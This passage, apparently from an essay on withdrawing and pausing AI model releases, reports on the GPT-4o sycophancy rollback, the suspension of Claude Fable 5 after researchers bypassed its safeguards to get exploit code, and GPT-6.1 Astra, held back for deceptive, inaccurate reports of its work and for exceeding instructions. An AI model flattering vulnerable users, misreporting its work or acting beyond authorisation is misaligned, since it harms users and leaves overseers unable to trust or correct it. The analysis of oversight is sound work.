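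Even a low-stakes setting can turn out badly. Christiano warns that a situation could deteriorate through thousands of small changes, none of which people understand. Applying the low-stakes idea to severe harm also raises a moral problem. When a system has 100 million users, one death is a tiny part of the total, but the stakes are extremely high for the person who dies. Calling the setting low-stakes assumes that the developer may add up gains and losses across people, which ex post contractualists deny.

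### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o from hundreds of millions of people within days. The update had made ChatGPT flatter its users, reinforce their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations about hunger, ChatGPT offered "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

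According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its tests of the update had mostly looked good. A small number of users had also tried the update in a comparison with the existing version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but did not measure it in the tests it used to approve releases. OpenAI released the update because the users' reactions were positive.

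Those reactions were a poor guide because people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. The small trial measured users' approval of the harmful behaviour, so running it for longer or with more users might not have prevented its failure.

The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If the update had severely harmed one in a million of them each week, it would have harmed nearly 300 people in four days. OpenAI's account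 does not include an estimate of the actual harm.

Four days is fast, but this defect was unusually easy to notice because a single absurd compliment could reveal it. Rolling back also helps only if the earlier version is safer. The rollback returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, and Sam Nelson's parents say drug advice from GPT-4o led to his death.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

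Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality right away, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the order gave no specific details of the government's concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and made it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

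Anthropic says that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same code. If so, the suspension did little to hinder attackers. But Anthropic did this testing itself, and the government had to decide before anyone had established what the technique could do. A precautionary pause to investigate is probably easier to justify when a model has been on sale for only three days than it would be later.

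Anthropic left the model unchanged and added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Since then, the new classifier has blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

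Anthropic argued that if every isolated bypass led to a withdrawal, companies could hardly release any advanced models, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). That seems right, because no known safeguard stops every bypass. A developer or government therefore has to decide how serious a bypass must be to justify a withdrawal, and Anthropic concedes that no agreed standard exists.

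Anthropic has since proposed scoring each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. The first criterion is the most useful because it addresses attributable harm. But Anthropic's example of the most severe class is a bypass already being used to devastate power grids or banks. A promise to start fixing the problem once Anthropic has confirmed such use would do little to protect the first victims.

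### The model OpenAI did not release

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October as planned. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behaviour than in its predecessor, including inaccurate accounts of what the model had done. The model also tended to exceed its instructions without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar". She also described a trade-off, since training a model to persist with difficult tasks can make it more likely to go beyond what the user has authorised.

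If a developer cancels a release before launch, the public isn't exposed to harms that monitoring has yet to detect, and nobody depends on the product yet. The developer's own testing can still harm outsiders, as happened in the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after holding back GPT-6.1. Mint's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by then OpenAI had also resumed the training it had paused in September, after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the reasons OpenAI had rejected GPT-6.1. The comparison shows that OpenAI accepted some decline in honesty from the last version it had released, but not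 whether GPT-6.2 is better or worse than GPT-6.1.

Other developers have held models back too. Google initially withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). On 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the training delay was proactive and not a response to any particular safety risk.

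### Obstacles to withdrawal

**Open weights.** If a developer has published a model's weights, its ability to correct the model depends on whether other people replace their copies. Suppose 1 million people run a model with the defect from the first example. The developer publishes a repaired version after two weeks, and 90% of users switch to it at once. The other 100,000 keep the old version, which harms ten of them a week. Over the next year, that adds 520 cases to the 200 that occurred before the repair.

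Someone running an open model can also leave out its safeguards, so the classifier that brought Fable 5 back would protect nobody from a user who chose not to run it. Publishing weights does let outsiders study the model, and it prevents any company or government from abruptly taking the model away from people who need it. A developer that wants these advantages can offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only after that has gone well. Harms that appear late are still a reason to wait a long time before publishing, because nobody can undo it.

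**Dependence.** Withdrawing a model can severely harm people who have come to depend on it. A business may have built its own product on the model, and a hospital may no longer have staff who can do the work without it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT in August 2025, the change distressed many users, and the company soon restored the old model for paying subscribers. A decision to withdraw a model should weigh the harm this would cause against the harm it would prevent.

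Dependence takes time to develop, so the three cases above were comparatively easy. The GPT-4o update and Fable 5 had each been available for only a few days, and the public never had access to GPT-6.1. These cases provide little evidence that a developer would withdraw a model that people had relied on for years. A developer can make withdrawal easier by keeping an older version available and helping business customers test it as a fallback.

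**The seller's interests.** OpenAI alone decided to launch the GPT-4o update, to withdraw it and to hold back GPT-6.1. A developer usually sees the evidence of harm first but loses money if it acts, so it has a reason to demand strong proof. Because users were openly mocking the GPT-4o update, OpenAI had both financial and reputational reasons to reverse it quickly. A developer would have much less reason to act if its model made lonely people use it for longer.

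### Rules fixed in advance

One remedy is for the developer to decide before release what would make it withdraw the system. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in established risk management, organizations set the criteria for an acceptable risk at the planning stage, then compare the results with those criteria. A developer that decides after release can lower its standard once it knows how much a withdrawal would cost.

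Suppose the developer expects 10 cases from other causes during a stage and commits to halting the release if it sees 20. The rule would halt a safe system by chance in about one stage in 300. It would halt a system that tripled the rate of harm 98% of the time, but one that raised the rate by half only 12% of the time. The commitment would let outsiders check whether the developer had kept its promise, and let staff act at once instead of arguing for hours.

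A numerical rule can only catch problems the developer thought to measure. No such rule would have stopped the GPT-4o update, because OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy. Some testers did feel uneasy about the update, and they were right. OpenAI has since promised to block launches over qualitative concerns even when its figures look good. The promise is sensible, but outsiders can hardly tell whether the company is keeping it.

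The two approaches work best together if either can stop a release and neither can overrule the other to continue it. Reaching the threshold would pause the rollout automatically, and people would then decide whether the alarm was false. They could also pause the rollout on a hunch. Some of these pauses would be needless, but they would cause little disruption while few people use the system.

Anthropic has adopted one fixed rule, a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained AI to research future models. This gives staff time to find only the problems that show up within two weeks. Its policy on stopping altogether is much vaguer. In an essay quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but he didn't specify what evidence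 would change that belief.

### What governments can stop

Regulators can act quickly when a product already needs their permission. Waymo needs a state permit to run driverless cars, so California could bar it from freeways. Chatbots need no such permit, so the US government used export controls to suspend Fable 5. These controls regulate who may receive a technology, not whether it is safe to use. The resulting order was based on nationality, but it also cut off Americans' access to the model.

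Article 93 of the EU's AI Act provides a more suitable power. It lets the European Commission require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. But the Commission would first have to gather evidence, largely from the developer, so a formal recall is likely to take far longer than the GPT-4o rollback.

Lawsuits are slower still. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, four months after it happened. The state alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI says that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found. No court has tested the allegations. A judgment might make developers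 more careful, but it would come too late to shorten the delay in this case.

### Learning at users' expense

The GPT-4o case supports the argument for gradual public release. OpenAI's tests missed the problem, and two days of ordinary use exposed it. The company also learned that many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. Testing before release can't easily reveal such a change, because testers have to guess what people will ask.

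An objection to learning from a release in this way is that the harm falls on users. OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so most users who received it didn't know they were taking part in an experiment. Future users get much of the benefit from what OpenAI learned, but anyone the update harmed gets none.

OpenAI could also have learned much of this lesson without a public release, by testing for flattery. Its published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, as Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), and its own testers had sensed a problem. Even when a defect appears only in real use, finding it rarely takes 500 million people. If one conversation in 1,000 goes visibly wrong, 10,000 users will produce plenty of examples within a day.

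OpenAI now plans to let volunteers try some updates before everyone else. Volunteers know they are testing something, and the developer can warn them what to look out for. But they may be a poor sample, because people who sign up to test a chatbot are probably less likely than other users to be in a crisis.
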